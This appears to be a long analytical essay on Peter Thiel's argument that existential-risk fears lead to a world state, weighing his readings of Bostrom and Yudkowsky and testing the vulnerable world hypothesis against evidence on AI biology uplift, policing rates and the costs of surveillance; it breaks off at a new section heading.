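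## Why does Peter Thiel say existential risk talk leads to a world state?

Like Luke Kemp, Peter Thiel thinks that concentrating power to prevent a catastrophe could cause one, but he argues from the Bible and from a libertarian distrust of the state. He says frightened people will accept almost anything from a ruler who promises them "peace and safety", and when the danger is global, they will look to a global government. He thinks that government would also be a catastrophe, which people overlook because they see it as the remedy for all the others.

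Thiel had developed most of this argument by early 2024. In Conversations with Tyler's *Political Theology* (2024), recorded on stage in Miami, he told the economist Tyler Cowen that any list of existential risks should include a totalitarian world government, which he found "at least as scary as the others". He gave a fuller account that October in a conversation with Peter Robinson (transcript, Hoover Institution, 2024).

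### How the Antichrist takes over

In the New Testament the Antichrist is a deceiver who denies Christ, and Christians later identified him with a tyrant who rules before the end of the world. Thiel uses the name for rulers such as Nero or Napoleon, for systems such as communism, and for the last dictator of a single world state. All of them aim to rule the whole world. He expects the Antichrist to imitate Christ and look like a great humanitarian, perhaps even "an effective altruist".

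Thiel admires two old novels about the Antichrist, Vladimir Solovyov's *A Short Story of the Antichrist* (1900) and Robert Hugh Benson's *Lord of the World* (1907), but he thinks they share a plot hole. In both, a charismatic man takes over the world by giving hypnotic speeches, and neither author explains why anyone submits. Thiel argues that they couldn't explain it because nobody before the First World War could imagine a weapon that might end everything. A novelist writing after 1945 could explain it easily, he says, because "the Antichrist takes over by talking about Armageddon".

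Robinson then played a clip from *One World or None*, a 1946 short film from the scientists' campaign for international control of the atomic bomb. Thiel said that the film's title and the question "Antichrist or Armageddon?" describe the same choice. The title makes one world sound good, so people choose it, whereas his question makes both options sound bad, so people look for a third.

Thiel thinks a world state would be bad for several reasons. Its absolute power would corrupt it, and nobody outside it would be left to check that power. Taxes would be high because nobody could move away, a situation he compared to "East Germany with no escape". To stop people from building dangerous AI, the state would have to monitor every keystroke everywhere. People might give up their freedom to such a state and it might still fail to prevent Armageddon.

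Thiel concludes that people should worry about both dangers but "way more" about the Antichrist, because no one is worried about it. Neglect can be a good reason to give a problem more attention, but it doesn't make the problem more likely or worse than a familiar one. Specialists probably don't neglect this one, either. Bostrom's 2002 article on existential risks already listed a repressive totalitarian world regime as one, and he later co-edited the book that included Bryan Caplan's writing on lasting tyranny.

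Thiel's central claim is that fear produces a world state, and the years after 1945 are the best test of it. People were frightened, but the campaign for world government failed because American and Soviet leaders distrusted each other too much to give up their weapons. So far, the record fits Bostrom's fear that governments will cooperate too little better than Thiel's fear that they will cooperate too much.

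Cowen similarly objected that a collapse into disorder was much more likely than a world state. He found it hard to imagine China taking over India or any single power ruling the Middle East. Thiel replied that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 he too would have expected chaos. Instead, he said, there was little further terrorism, and Americans got the Patriot Act and close tracking of their money.

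That is a good example of fear enlarging a state, but no country gave up its sovereignty to a body above it. Thiel's best answer is that one state's powers can spread abroad without a world constitution. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, he called "tax treaties, financial surveillance, and sanctions architecture" features of an "Antichrist-like system" in one of his private lectures in San Francisco in autumn 2025.

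Reason, a libertarian magazine, calls the lectures "surprisingly libertarian" and compares them to *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), in which the economist Robert Higgs argued that American government grew in each national emergency and never shrank all the way back. This version of Thiel's argument doesn't rely on scripture, and historians can test it. It is a reason to insist on time limits for emergency powers, but much less of a reason to expect a world government, since Higgs was writing about one country.

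Thiel's scriptural evidence is weak. He calls "peace and safety" the slogan of the Antichrist and cites a verse from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. In that verse, sudden destruction comes upon people while they are saying "peace and safety," and Paul doesn't mention the Antichrist. The usual interpretation is that Paul is describing complacency, which would make the verse at least as awkward for people who think the dangers of AI are exaggerated as for people who want to regulate it.

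### The restrainer

If fear leads so easily to a world state, Thiel has to explain why there isn't one yet. He finds an answer in Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians, which mentions a *katechon* (Greek for "restrainer") that holds back the "man of lawlessness". The theologian Christensen points out in *Antichrist or Armageddon?* that Paul never explains what the *katechon* is. Thiel came to the idea through Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who joined the Nazi party. Farrow (2026) writes in *Corrupting the Katechon* that the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver introduced Thiel to Schmitt's ideas decades ago.

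Thiel's main example of a restrainer is anti-communism between 1949 and 1989. He told Cowen that it stopped the communists from taking over the world, although it was violent, hard to justify morally and "not really that Christian". He also thinks a restrainer can turn into the thing it restrains. In his view, the anti-communists could have gone home once they had won, but they set about running a "new world order". An Antichrist might also come to power by posing as the restrainer, for example as the person who will save everyone from climate change. In the lectures, Thiel called the United States the natural candidate for both restrainer and Antichrist.

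Thiel told Cowen that he wouldn't put too much weight on the concept. It deserves more suspicion, because it permits the same emergency reasoning that he warns against. Reason quotes him saying that under anti-communism "you could do some pretty bad stuff because the communists were so much worse". He also praised the CIA of the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s for being a "rogue thing" outside the State Department. If the prospect of a world state excuses "pretty bad stuff", a government could exploit fear of the Antichrist just as another exploits fear of Armageddon.

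Some students of René Girard, the French thinker who taught Thiel at Stanford, object on related grounds. Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I* argues that Girard spent his career exposing the violence that societies rest on, so nobody can use his work to sanctify violence that keeps order.

When Thiel brought his lectures to Rome in March 2026, Avvenire, a newspaper owned by the Italian bishops' conference, went further. It wrote that he favours replacing democracy with an elite that would "monitor and protect humanity" from the Antichrist, according to *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome* (Bove, 2026). But in San Francisco Thiel had refused to offer any "systematic formula" for resisting the Antichrist and told his audience to think for themselves. Avvenire presented a danger in Thiel's reasoning as his programme, much as Thiel does with Bostrom's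 reasoning.

### What Bostrom wrote and what Thiel says he wrote

In the Hoover interview, Robinson read out what he said was a quotation from Bostrom's paper, saying that "nukes, pandemic dangers, techno threats" call for effective global governance. That list is not in the paper. A second transcript, The Singju Post's *Apocalypse Now?* (2024), also attributes the words to Robinson, not Thiel. Robinson may have meant them as an explanation, and they barely misrepresent Bostrom, who does think that problems of international coordination need effective global governance. But Robinson went straight on to Franklin Roosevelt's hopes for the United Nations as a kind of world parliament, and Thiel agreed that it was the same idea. In under a minute, they had gone from global governance to world government, although Bostrom's term also covers strong multilateral institutions.

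Thiel's summaries of Bostrom's paper are less accurate than Robinson's. He described it to Cowen as an essay on how to stop all the risks from AI, but its main examples are an easily made nuclear bomb, a safe first strike, a much hotter climate and a physics experiment. He told Robinson that Bostrom's solution includes forcing people "to not have too diverse a set of views". Bostrom writes about diverse *motives*. He worries about the few people who would destroy civilisation if they could, but doesn't expect much from trying to change their motives.

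The worst distortion is in the second San Francisco lecture, where Thiel named Bostrom, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who "argue for world government to stop science". Bostrom argues for nearly the opposite. He thinks that halting technology would be a disaster, and calls the effect of past inventions on human life "overwhelmingly positive". His conclusions, which the forum page *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom* reproduces, concern a world where innovation continues "rapidly along a wide frontier". He intends policing and governance to let people keep inventing things safely, and would restrict some research without stopping science as a whole.

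Thiel could have made his point better by quoting Bostrom's statement that even someone attached to their own country's independence could "reasonably prefer" a world government if the alternative were as terrible as a nuclear holocaust. This is the bargain Thiel warns about, though Bostrom makes it depend on what the alternative really is. Thiel can reply that anyone who wanted to rule the world would say the alternative was a holocaust, and most citizens would have no way to check.

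Thiel has less to say about what to do if the danger is real. Some of Bostrom's readers have complained online, slightly unfairly, that he accepts the dilemma, says a world state would be worse than the danger, and stops there. He did tell Robinson that countries should keep trading but let people who don't believe in free trade negotiate the treaties. He also said that stopping technology would be more dangerous than continuing, because people in an economy without growth would fight over a fixed pie and end up with a more totalitarian government. That is an argument against stagnation, but it doesn't help a society in which anyone can destroy a city with glass and a battery.

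### From the pulpit to AI policy

By 2025 Thiel was using the argument mainly against people who want to slow down AI. He told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that one-world governance was the "default political solution" to existential risks. Joe Lonsdale, another co-founder of Palantir, cites this remark with approval in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*. Thiel also said in the interview, which The Nerd Reich's *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* quotes, that the Antichrist would talk about existential risk "nonstop".

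Thiel gave the first of his San Francisco lectures on 15 September. He said that in the seventeenth or eighteenth century the Antichrist would have been an evil scientist, but that today he would be a Luddite, "someone like Greta or Eliezer". Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* notes in its headline that Thiel had once funded Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* that the legionnaires don't know whom they serve. By campaigning for worldwide treaties, harmonised rules and AI moratoriums, they build institutions that a later tyrant could take over. This is the most plausible form of Thiel's claim, since it doesn't require anyone to want a world state, and it closely resembles Bostrom's own worry about turnkey totalitarianism. But it needs evidence that treaties make a world state more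 likely. The Paris climate agreement lets each country set its own target, and the United States has withdrawn from it twice.

Thiel and Sam Wolfe also published two essays in First Things, a conservative religious magazine, in November 2025 and July 2026. Lichtenberg reads the second as a portrait of a regulator who appeals to existential risk. The extracts in Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026) are mostly about Pope Benedict XVI and his suspicion of Hans Küng, a theologian who wanted a shared global ethic to bring peace between religions. In them, Thiel also says it is quaint to imagine the Antichrist writing in a university, because nobody would notice what a professor wrote. That remark fits badly with the attack on Bostrom.

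In July 2026 Thiel told the Aspen Ideas Festival that Pope Leo XIV was indirectly working for the Chinese Communists. According to Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel’s antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race*, he reasoned that the pope's calls to regulate AI would slow American companies and help China. This objection is hard to reconcile with the fear of a world state, because the rules would give China an advantage only if China ignored them, and then the world would remain divided between rivals. Either objection could be fair to some proposal, but they can't both be true of the same one.

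Thiel has also said that AI itself may concentrate power. He told Cowen that its returns to scale were "incredible" and that he was uncomfortable with how much it centralises. Someone with that worry might want rules to keep a few companies from becoming too powerful.

### The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want

Yudkowsky does want an international treaty backed by force. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argue that if anybody used present methods to build an AI much more intelligent than people, it would kill everyone. To prevent this, they want states to gather the computer chips that can train or run more powerful AIs into places where observers from several countries could monitor them. They suggest setting the limit on unmonitored chips as low as eight of the most advanced chips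 of 2024, about what one server holds. Publishing research on more powerful AI methods would be illegal. If a country went ahead regardless, they say, the others should be prepared to destroy its data centres, even at the risk of war.

Monitoring chips, as this treaty mostly does, is a much smaller task than monitoring people with Bostrom's surveillance necklace. Only a few companies can manufacture the most advanced chips, and large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Inspectors could therefore find most of the dangerous equipment without seeing what ordinary people type. The treaty also needs no world government, since the states that signed it would enforce it.

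Thiel's fears still have some basis. A ban on publishing research does stop some science, and enforcing it would require somebody to read what researchers write. If AI methods improved anyway, people would need fewer chips to build something dangerous, and inspectors would have to check smaller and smaller computers. Taken far enough, this would become the monitoring of every keystroke that Thiel described to Robinson. Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban the research partly to keep that process from starting. Their treaty would also bind countries that never signed it, which would feel to those countries much like being ruled.

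### Palantir

Many of Thiel's critics start with his business. He co-founded and chairs Palantir. *Peter Thiel and the Politics of the Antichrist* (Guerra, 2026) reports that the company's Gotham software has served security and intelligence agencies around the world for years. Douthat suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist might find Palantir's technology useful. In a parliamentary session the same month as the Rome lectures, Italian lawmakers called for more transparency about their government's dealings with the company. Lichtenberg thinks it too convenient that Thiel's Antichrist looks "exactly like the people who want to regulate Peter Thiel".

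Thiel's financial interest in weak regulation is a good reason to check his claims, and his account of Bostrom shows that they need checking. But he could still be right that frightened people might accept a world state, even though he has that interest and sells software to intelligence agencies.

The harder problem is whether Thiel's warning is consistent with the work of Palantir, which he co-founded. Palantir helps governments combine and search their records, and if a world state would depend on monitoring everyone, that makes such a state easier to run. Thiel could answer that Palantir strengthens separate nations, and that strong nations hold back a world state. But he would then be defending surveillance as necessary to prevent something worse, and he says himself that a restrainer can become what it was meant to restrain.

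## Is the world vulnerable in the way the argument requires?

Thiel criticises the remedy but says little about the danger, and the remedy is needed only if the danger is real. For the surveillance necklace to be necessary, mass destruction has to become easy, defences have to lag behind, enough people have to be willing to attack, and every narrower safeguard has to fail. Bostrom gives reasons to think that each of these could happen. He doesn't try to show that they will, and he says that arguing for the vulnerable world hypothesis is not a primary purpose of his paper.

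Nobody can test the hypothesis directly. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen points out that it concerns every technology people might ever invent, which is far more than anyone could explore. Even inventing a cheap way to end civilisation would show only that disaster was possible, whereas the hypothesis is that it is close to inevitable. Nielsen also describes a rival, the Friendly World Hypothesis, according to which people are extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as weak as they are now. He thinks many enthusiasts for technology assume this without arguing for it. A sceptic who shows that Bostrom hasn't proved his case would therefore still need evidence for the friendly hypothesis.

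### Is mass destruction getting cheaper?

The economist Robin Hanson read Bostrom's paper in 2018, before *Global Policy* published it. In a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he noted that many people in the technology industry were saying that small groups could do more and more damage, whether with bombs, germs or hacking. He had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of these.

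Hanson added remarks by two other people. The writer Kevin Kelly had claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, had plotted an index of how deadly weapons are in theory. It rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But per dollar, the Kalashnikov rifle and nuclear weapons came out about level, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. (One of Hanson's readers objected that a thief doesn't pay what a weapon cost to build, which is true, but stealing a nuclear weapon is hardly easy.)

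This is a good reason to doubt anyone who says the danger is already growing. It is much weaker evidence about the future, because the record would look the same in a vulnerable world that hadn't yet drawn its black ball. Nielsen quotes Admiral William Leahy on the atomic bomb: "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy. His experience of explosives misled him because the bomb depended on physics that nobody had understood a few decades earlier.

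But the atomic bomb also cost the United States more than $20 billion in 2023 money. It shows that science can suddenly make weapons far more destructive, but not that science can suddenly put such a weapon in one person's hands. Bostrom's case for the surveillance necklace requires the latter.

Some people argue that if there were an easy way to cause a catastrophe, it would have happened naturally by now. Nielsen replies that billions of years of chance events explore only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange matter, whereas someone who understands the science can go straight to the dangerous ones. He imagines a planet covered in metal dust, with an atmosphere that smothers ordinary flames. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, and would think a worldwide fire absurd until they learned enough chemistry to start one. He hasn't done the detailed calculations to check that such a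 planet could exist, but the example illustrates how a world could be vulnerable for a very long time without anyone suspecting it.

Nielsen suspects people's opinions on these questions depend heavily on their training. Physicists and chemists have repeatedly seen simple rules produce astonishing effects, and economists mostly haven't. But training can't explain every disagreement, since Hanson studied physics before economics.

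### A laboratory trial

The most direct recent evidence on whether barriers are falling concerns AI and biology. Language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, do well on written tests of biological knowledge, and researchers worry that they could teach beginners to do dangerous laboratory work. The few earlier studies of people doing laboratory work either had at most ten participants or were short.

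*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a much larger randomised trial by Hong and colleagues. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and set them five tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Only one of the two groups had help from language models. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and independent judges assessed the results. The groups did not differ significantly on the main outcome.

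That counts against the claim that chatbots had turned beginners into capable virologists by mid-2025. But a trial this small could find no significant difference even if AI helped. Divided equally, 153 people make two groups of about 76, which is enough to detect only a large effect. If 10 per cent of novices had succeeded without AI, for example, AI would have had to raise that to about 27 per cent for the trial to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. The trial also provides little evidence about the stronger models released since, or about people with some training, whom a model might help more.

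The hypothesis requires only that devastating capabilities arrive "at some point", so no single trial could refute it. Such trials are valuable because researchers can repeat them, and if the barrier in biology is falling gradually, a series of them should show it.

### Would defences lag behind?

Bostrom says less about defence than his argument needs. He writes that the world would become permanently vulnerable if no technology could protect against a weapon and nobody forgot how to make it, and he suggests that nuclear weapons may be an example. But he doesn't argue that destruction will generally keep its advantage over defence, and one example is weak support for that generalisation.

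Nielsen once thought that the laws of physics and the existing level of technology settled whether a cheap recipe for catastrophe existed. He now thinks this too simple. The danger of a germ depends on the immune systems of the people it infects, and the danger of a fire depends on building materials, fire engines and laws. An invention that would ruin one generation might therefore be manageable for the next. This gives some hope, but a new invention can also disable an old defence. Bostrom notes that better sensors, drones and AI threaten to undermine nuclear deterrence, especially for countries with small arsenals.

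The nuclear case is also the best evidence that the world has already been vulnerable in some way. Bostrom cites President Kennedy's belief that the Cuban missile crisis had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of leading to nuclear war, and a 2013 estimate that put the chance of avoiding such a war throughout the Cold War below 50 per cent. Other scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think the danger was always very low. Either way, the danger came from a few governments, and monitoring their citizens with cameras would have done almost nothing to reduce it.

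### Who belongs to the apocalyptic residual?

Bostrom supports his figure of one undeterrable person in a million by arguing that people vary so much that some will do anything, however immoral or self-defeating. He lists hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and plain curiosity among the possible motives. This variation makes it very likely that such people exist, but it doesn't help much in estimating whether there are 80 of them or 80,000.

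Before turning against longtermism, Émile Torres argued in *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) that researchers had studied the weapons and neglected the people who might use them. Torres pointed out that most terrorists have goals that require humanity to survive. The Irish Republican Army wanted to reclaim Northern Ireland and Islamic State wanted to rule the Middle East, and neither could have succeeded by killing everyone there.

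Torres lists several kinds of people who might want to end the world: fanatics who believe it must be destroyed to be saved, extreme environmentalists, and people like school shooters who simply want to kill as many as possible. The list also includes some negative utilitarians, who think morality is only about reducing suffering and could conclude that a world without people would be better. Torres didn't estimate how many such people there are, and nobody seems to have produced a reliable count since.

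Even these people have different aims. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, an academic chapter, distinguishes four: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, setting off a global war, and causing extinction. Someone who wants to bring down industrial society so that the survivors can live more simply would not want a weapon that kills everyone. The number of potential users will therefore differ from one black ball to another.

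Governments can also bargain with some of the people Bostrom counts. An extortionist wants money and may settle for less than he asked for. Nobody can buy off a cult that wants the end of the world for its own sake, but such cults are rarer and may find it harder to recruit competent people. This is only partly reassuring because, as Bostrom says, al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. Both had money and followers, yet neither obtained anything that could devastate civilisation, which is evidence that the work was too hard for them.

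Bostrom's figure of one in a million is a guess, but a rough check against airline pilots suggests it is plausible. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew an airliner into a mountainside, killing himself and the other 149 people on board. Investigators have blamed pilots for a handful of similar crashes since the 1980s. The world has only a few hundred thousand airline pilots at any time, so the rate among them is probably above one in a million, even though the profession screens its members. However, most of these pilots seem mainly to have wanted to die, which is very different from wanting to destroy a city.

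The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, warns against treating the residual as a fixed list of people. He wants researchers to study what makes someone join it, and he proposes that totalitarian rule is an important cause. His example comes from Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which a young scientist sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If Ćirković is right, intrusive surveillance could create more of the people it is supposed to catch. His hypothesis is plausible, but he supports it with a novel rather than data, so researchers still need to test it.

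### How many attackers would the police have to stop?

Let $R$ be the number of people in the residual (8,000 at Bostrom's rate), $s$ the share of their attempts that would work if nobody interfered, and $q$ the share that the police stop. If each person tries once, the expected number of successful attacks is

$$R \times s \times (1-q).$$

With $R = 8000$ and every attempt workable, this falls below one only if the police stop more than 99.9875 per cent of attempts, a higher rate than any police force achieves against any common crime.

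The result is very sensitive to the guesses. Keeping the expected number of attacks below one may also not be enough, since an expected 0.8 attacks still means a 55 per cent chance of at least one. The last column of the table gives the interception rate that would keep the chance of any attack succeeding to 1 per cent.

| People in the residual | Attempts that would work | Needed for fewer than one expected success | Needed for a 1% chance of any success |
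|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | all | 99.99% | 99.9999% |
| 80 | all | 98.75% | 99.99% |
| 8,000 | 1 in 100 | 98.75% | 99.99% |
| 80 | 1 in 100 | no interception | 98.7% |

If the residual is a hundred times smaller than Bostrom thinks and 99 attempts in 100 fail on their own, the first standard requires no policing at all. Nobody knows enough to rule that out. But the last column shows that if one person could kill billions with a weapon, police would have to stop nearly every attempt, even under the most optimistic row's assumptions.

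The standard is quite different for a weapon that destroys one city. If each attack killed a million people, it would take about 1,200 successful attacks to reach Bostrom's threshold for devastation, and the police could stay below that by stopping 85 per cent of 8,000 attempts. Losing a thousand cities would still be horrifying, and nobody would call the policing a success. But Bostrom's one in a million refers to people who would destroy a city, and the number who would knowingly kill everyone, including their own families, is presumably much smaller. Applying that figure to a weapon that needs only one user to devastate the world therefore exaggerates the danger, unless many attackers would use such a weapon without understanding what it could do.

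The task gets harder over time. About 130 million people are born each year, so at Bostrom's rate about 130 more people would join the residual each year, and the police would have to remain this effective for as long as the weapon remained easy to make.

The same formula helps to assess Ćirković's worry about radicalisation. A system that stopped half of all attempts would achieve nothing if it doubled the number of people making them, whereas one that stopped 99.98 per cent would have to multiply that number by 5,000 to achieve nothing. Radicalisation is therefore a much stronger objection to weak surveillance than to nearly perfect surveillance, but any country trying to build a nearly perfect system would have a weak one for years first.

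Surveillance for hostile preparations wouldn't give warning of an accident. In an example of Torres's, 500 people have access to a "doomsday button", and each has a 1 per cent chance of pressing it by mistake in any decade. The chance that at least one of them does so within a decade is over 99 per cent, but cameras would show only people doing their ordinary jobs. If error is the main danger, limiting how many people have access matters more than watching everyone else.

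### Does only a general solution suffice?

Bostrom wants protection against every sort of black ball because he thinks nobody can tell which sort is coming. Ćirković objects that invention is far less random than this implies. He proposes mapping the possible technologies in advance to identify the dangerous ones, much as a good mechanic knows which parts of a car are likely to fail. People could then avoid developing the black balls and would have less need of police to deal with the consequences.

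It is hard to believe that anyone could make a complete map of future discoveries. Ćirković replies that engineers have often achieved what experts called impossible, and that sceptics bear the burden of proof. But past successes such as aeroplanes are not evidence that anyone can foresee new discoveries. The map could also help the wrong people. Nielsen thinks that early warnings about AI inspired several power-oriented people to start what became the leading AI companies. A rough map would still be useful, since a government could guard a dangerous field of research without knowing exactly what researchers might find.

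The hypothesis also assumes that technological development continues. Bostrom regards a permanent halt as an existential catastrophe, but a reader who disagrees could in principle favour one. Somebody would then have to enforce the halt everywhere, possibly by surveillance.

### If the hypothesis is merely not improbable

The case for the necklace depends on all four premises. Someone who gave each premise a 50 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all four together a chance of about 6 per cent. At 80 per cent each, the figure is 41 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how someone can find every premise plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

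Bostrom's rule overstates the case for surveillance by making the reason for drastic measures grow with the probability of the hypothesis. The hypothesis would also be true if the black ball were a safe first strike or a slow-acting pollutant, and cameras do little about either. The case for the necklace depends on the smaller probability of an easy weapon that cameras would catch but narrower measures would miss. The hypothesis also doesn't specify when the black ball would appear. If the weapon is three centuries away, a system built now would impose its burdens and dangers for three centuries before it protected anyone.

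A six per cent chance of 1.2 billion deaths means 72 million expected deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War. So Bostrom is right that people shouldn't ignore the hypothesis just because they think it is probably false. But the same reasoning applies to unlikely disasters that surveillance might cause. Hanson warns that "bad cases make bad law", and that it may be very hard to weigh extreme, improbable scenarios that favour more government against equally extreme ones that favour less.

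When a danger is serious but uncertain, and not known to be close, it is sensible to start with measures that people could reverse or would want anyway, and to look for evidence that would justify going further. Some black balls might give only hours of warning, as Bostrom would point out, but a skill that takes beginners months to learn probably won't become easy overnight. If novices in a later trial completed the laboratory tasks without much trouble, governments would have good reason to tighten control of laboratories and their suppliers, which they could do without filming everyone else.

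## What would ubiquitous surveillance cost the people who live under it?

Filming everyone would do harm even if it worked, and Bostrom leaves others to work out most of that harm. No country has run anything like the surveillance necklace he describes, so the evidence comes from weaker systems, most of which governments built to catch terrorists or violent criminals. That evidence bears on four objections. People who know that the state is watching may say and read less. They live at the mercy of the watchers even if the watchers leave them alone. Software that looks for rare plotters will accuse many innocent people. A government that owns the system can also turn it to other uses.

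### Reading and speaking less

In June 2013 newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency (NSA) contractor. The documents showed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk and drawing on data from large internet companies. It had been doing so for years, but most people only found out that month, so comparing their behaviour before and after gives a rough measure of how knowing about surveillance affects people.

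Some of the clearest data come from Wikipedia. The US Department of Homeland Security has a list of keywords for monitoring social media, and 48 English Wikipedia articles match the terms it lists under terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". From January 2012 until the disclosures, these articles averaged 2.78 million views a month. From then until August 2014 they averaged 2.25 million, 19 per cent less.

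The article on Hamas distorts these averages because its traffic rose sharply during two wars in Gaza. Without that article, a statistical model that accounts for existing trends estimates an immediate fall of about 24 per cent. Monthly views had been growing by about 41,000 each month before the disclosures, and afterwards they shrank by about 26,000 each month. But traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole also dropped by about 15 per cent that June, so the disclosures may explain only about 10 percentage points of the fall. The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker still, since the change in trend is not statistically significant when the Hamas article is included.

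Other evidence is mixed. Google searches for privacy-sensitive terms fell by about 5 per cent after the disclosures, but Bing users changed their behaviour only briefly. In a survey, 415 internet users rated how likely they would be to avoid the 48 topics if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly below the midpoint.

Surveillance probably deters some people from lawful reading, but the measured effect is modest. A defender of the surveillance necklace could say that a tenth fewer visits to some encyclopedia articles matters very little compared with preventing a billion deaths. People also carry phones that record where they go, and most still argue about politics.

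The necklace would be much harder to escape, however. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency, reviewed the NSA's collection of phone records and expected people with lawful reasons for secrecy, such as journalists' sources, to give up sensitive calls, make fewer of them, or go to great trouble to hide them (PCLOB, 2014). Someone wearing a camera and a microphone at home can't hide anything, so they could only give up sensitive conversations or have fewer of them.

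The legal scholar Neil Richards thinks the greatest harm is to new ideas. People usually try out an unpopular thought in private before they defend it in public, and he argues that surveillance inclines them to "the mainstream and the boring". Nobody can measure this loss directly, because it consists of arguments that people never made. A government could reduce it by promising to act only on preparations for mass destruction, but only if people believed the promise and trusted the next government to keep it.

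### The watcher who does nothing

Suppose officers never misuse a recording and people get used to being recorded. The philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom still gives a reason to object. He argues that a person is unfree if somebody else has the power to interfere in their life at will, even if that power goes unused. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. The slave may do whatever he likes, but only because the master allows it, and he has to keep the master happy. The historian Quentin Skinner applied this idea to the Snowden disclosures. He thought people lost freedom because officials could read their emails at will, whether or not anyone did.

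PCLOB came to a similar view from the evidence. It found no bad faith or misconduct by anyone who ran the phone programme and attributed the rule breaches to technical complexity and scale. It still objected that routinely collecting the whole nation's calling records "fundamentally shifts the balance of power between the state and its citizens".

Pettit doesn't oppose strong states as such. On his theory, a state doesn't dominate its citizens if they control it on equal terms, and private people can dominate one another too. Bostrom's defenders therefore have a good reply. If anyone could easily make a bomb, everyone would live at the mercy of any neighbour with a grudge, so a republican might accept a great deal of surveillance to end that, provided that citizens controlled the surveillance.

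The phone programme shows how hard that control is to achieve, even in a democracy with independent courts. A special court first approved the programme under the Patriot Act in May 2006, after hearing only from the government's lawyers. No judge wrote an opinion explaining the legal reasoning until August 2013, after the leak. Former judges of the court told PCLOB that judges would decide such cases much better if they heard opposing views.

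The board recommended ending the programme. About a year later it still listed that recommendation as "not implemented", as Common Dreams (2015) reported, but Congress did end bulk collection in June 2015. American democracy corrected the mistake, but only after Edward Snowden, a contractor, had secretly copied documents and passed them to journalists. Under the system that Bostrom describes, the authorities wouldn't need to break encryption, because they could watch what people typed. A future Snowden would be wearing a necklace that recorded him copying the files. The board was fragile too. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum.

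### False alarms

Almost everyone whom the software flagged would be innocent, because plotters are so rare. Let $b$ be the share of people who are plotters, $s$ the share of plotters whom the system catches, and $f$ the share of innocent people it flags by mistake. Then

$$\frac{\text{innocent people flagged}}{\text{plotters caught}} \approx \frac{f}{s \times b}.$$

At Bostrom's rate of one plotter per million people, a surveillance system that caught every plotter but wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of innocent people would flag eight million innocent people worldwide, or 1,000 for each plotter.

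Bostrom thinks a terrified public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for each plotter, though what terrified people would accept is no guide to what is fair. Even that ratio would require a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent, or 0.0001 per cent if there were only 80 plotters in the world. The system would therefore do more harm to innocent people, relative to the good it does, if the world is less dangerous than he fears.

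These figures also hold only if the system assesses each person once, whereas the necklace would assess everyone continuously. If the false alarm rate were 0.1 per cent a day and the errors fell at random, about 2.4 billion people would set off at least one false alarm each year. To keep the total to 800,000 false alarms a year, the device could raise no more than one for every 3.65 million days of wear.

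The Metropolitan Police reported that live facial recognition in London produced ten false alerts from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, or about one in 300,000. That error rate is very low, but still about twelve times too high for the necklace, and matching faces to a list of wanted people is much easier than recognising preparations for an unknown weapon. Eight of the ten people were Black. Ten cases are too few to prove bias, but there is no good reason to assume that errors would fall evenly.

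A false alarm needn't lead to prison, because an officer would check the feed first. If 0.1 per cent of people set off a false alarm each day, officers would have eight million to check. At five minutes each, that would take about 83,000 officers, fewer than the police forces of England and Wales employ. An officer would check the average person's feed about once every three years. Many people would accept that if the alternative were the destruction of cities.

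The check is less reassuring if the officers make the same mistakes as the software. A chemistry teacher's garage may look suspicious to both. Officers would also tend to send a police unit, because wrongly dismissing an alarm could make them responsible for a million deaths, while sending a unit to the wrong house would only disrupt someone's evening. Even if they cleared 99 per cent of the innocent people flagged, 80,000 a day would still face further questions or a visit.

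Bostrom suggests showing each suspicious feed to 100 random citizens, which would spread the responsibility. But with eight million alarms a day, every person on Earth would have to watch a stranger's feed about once every ten days.

### New uses for old systems

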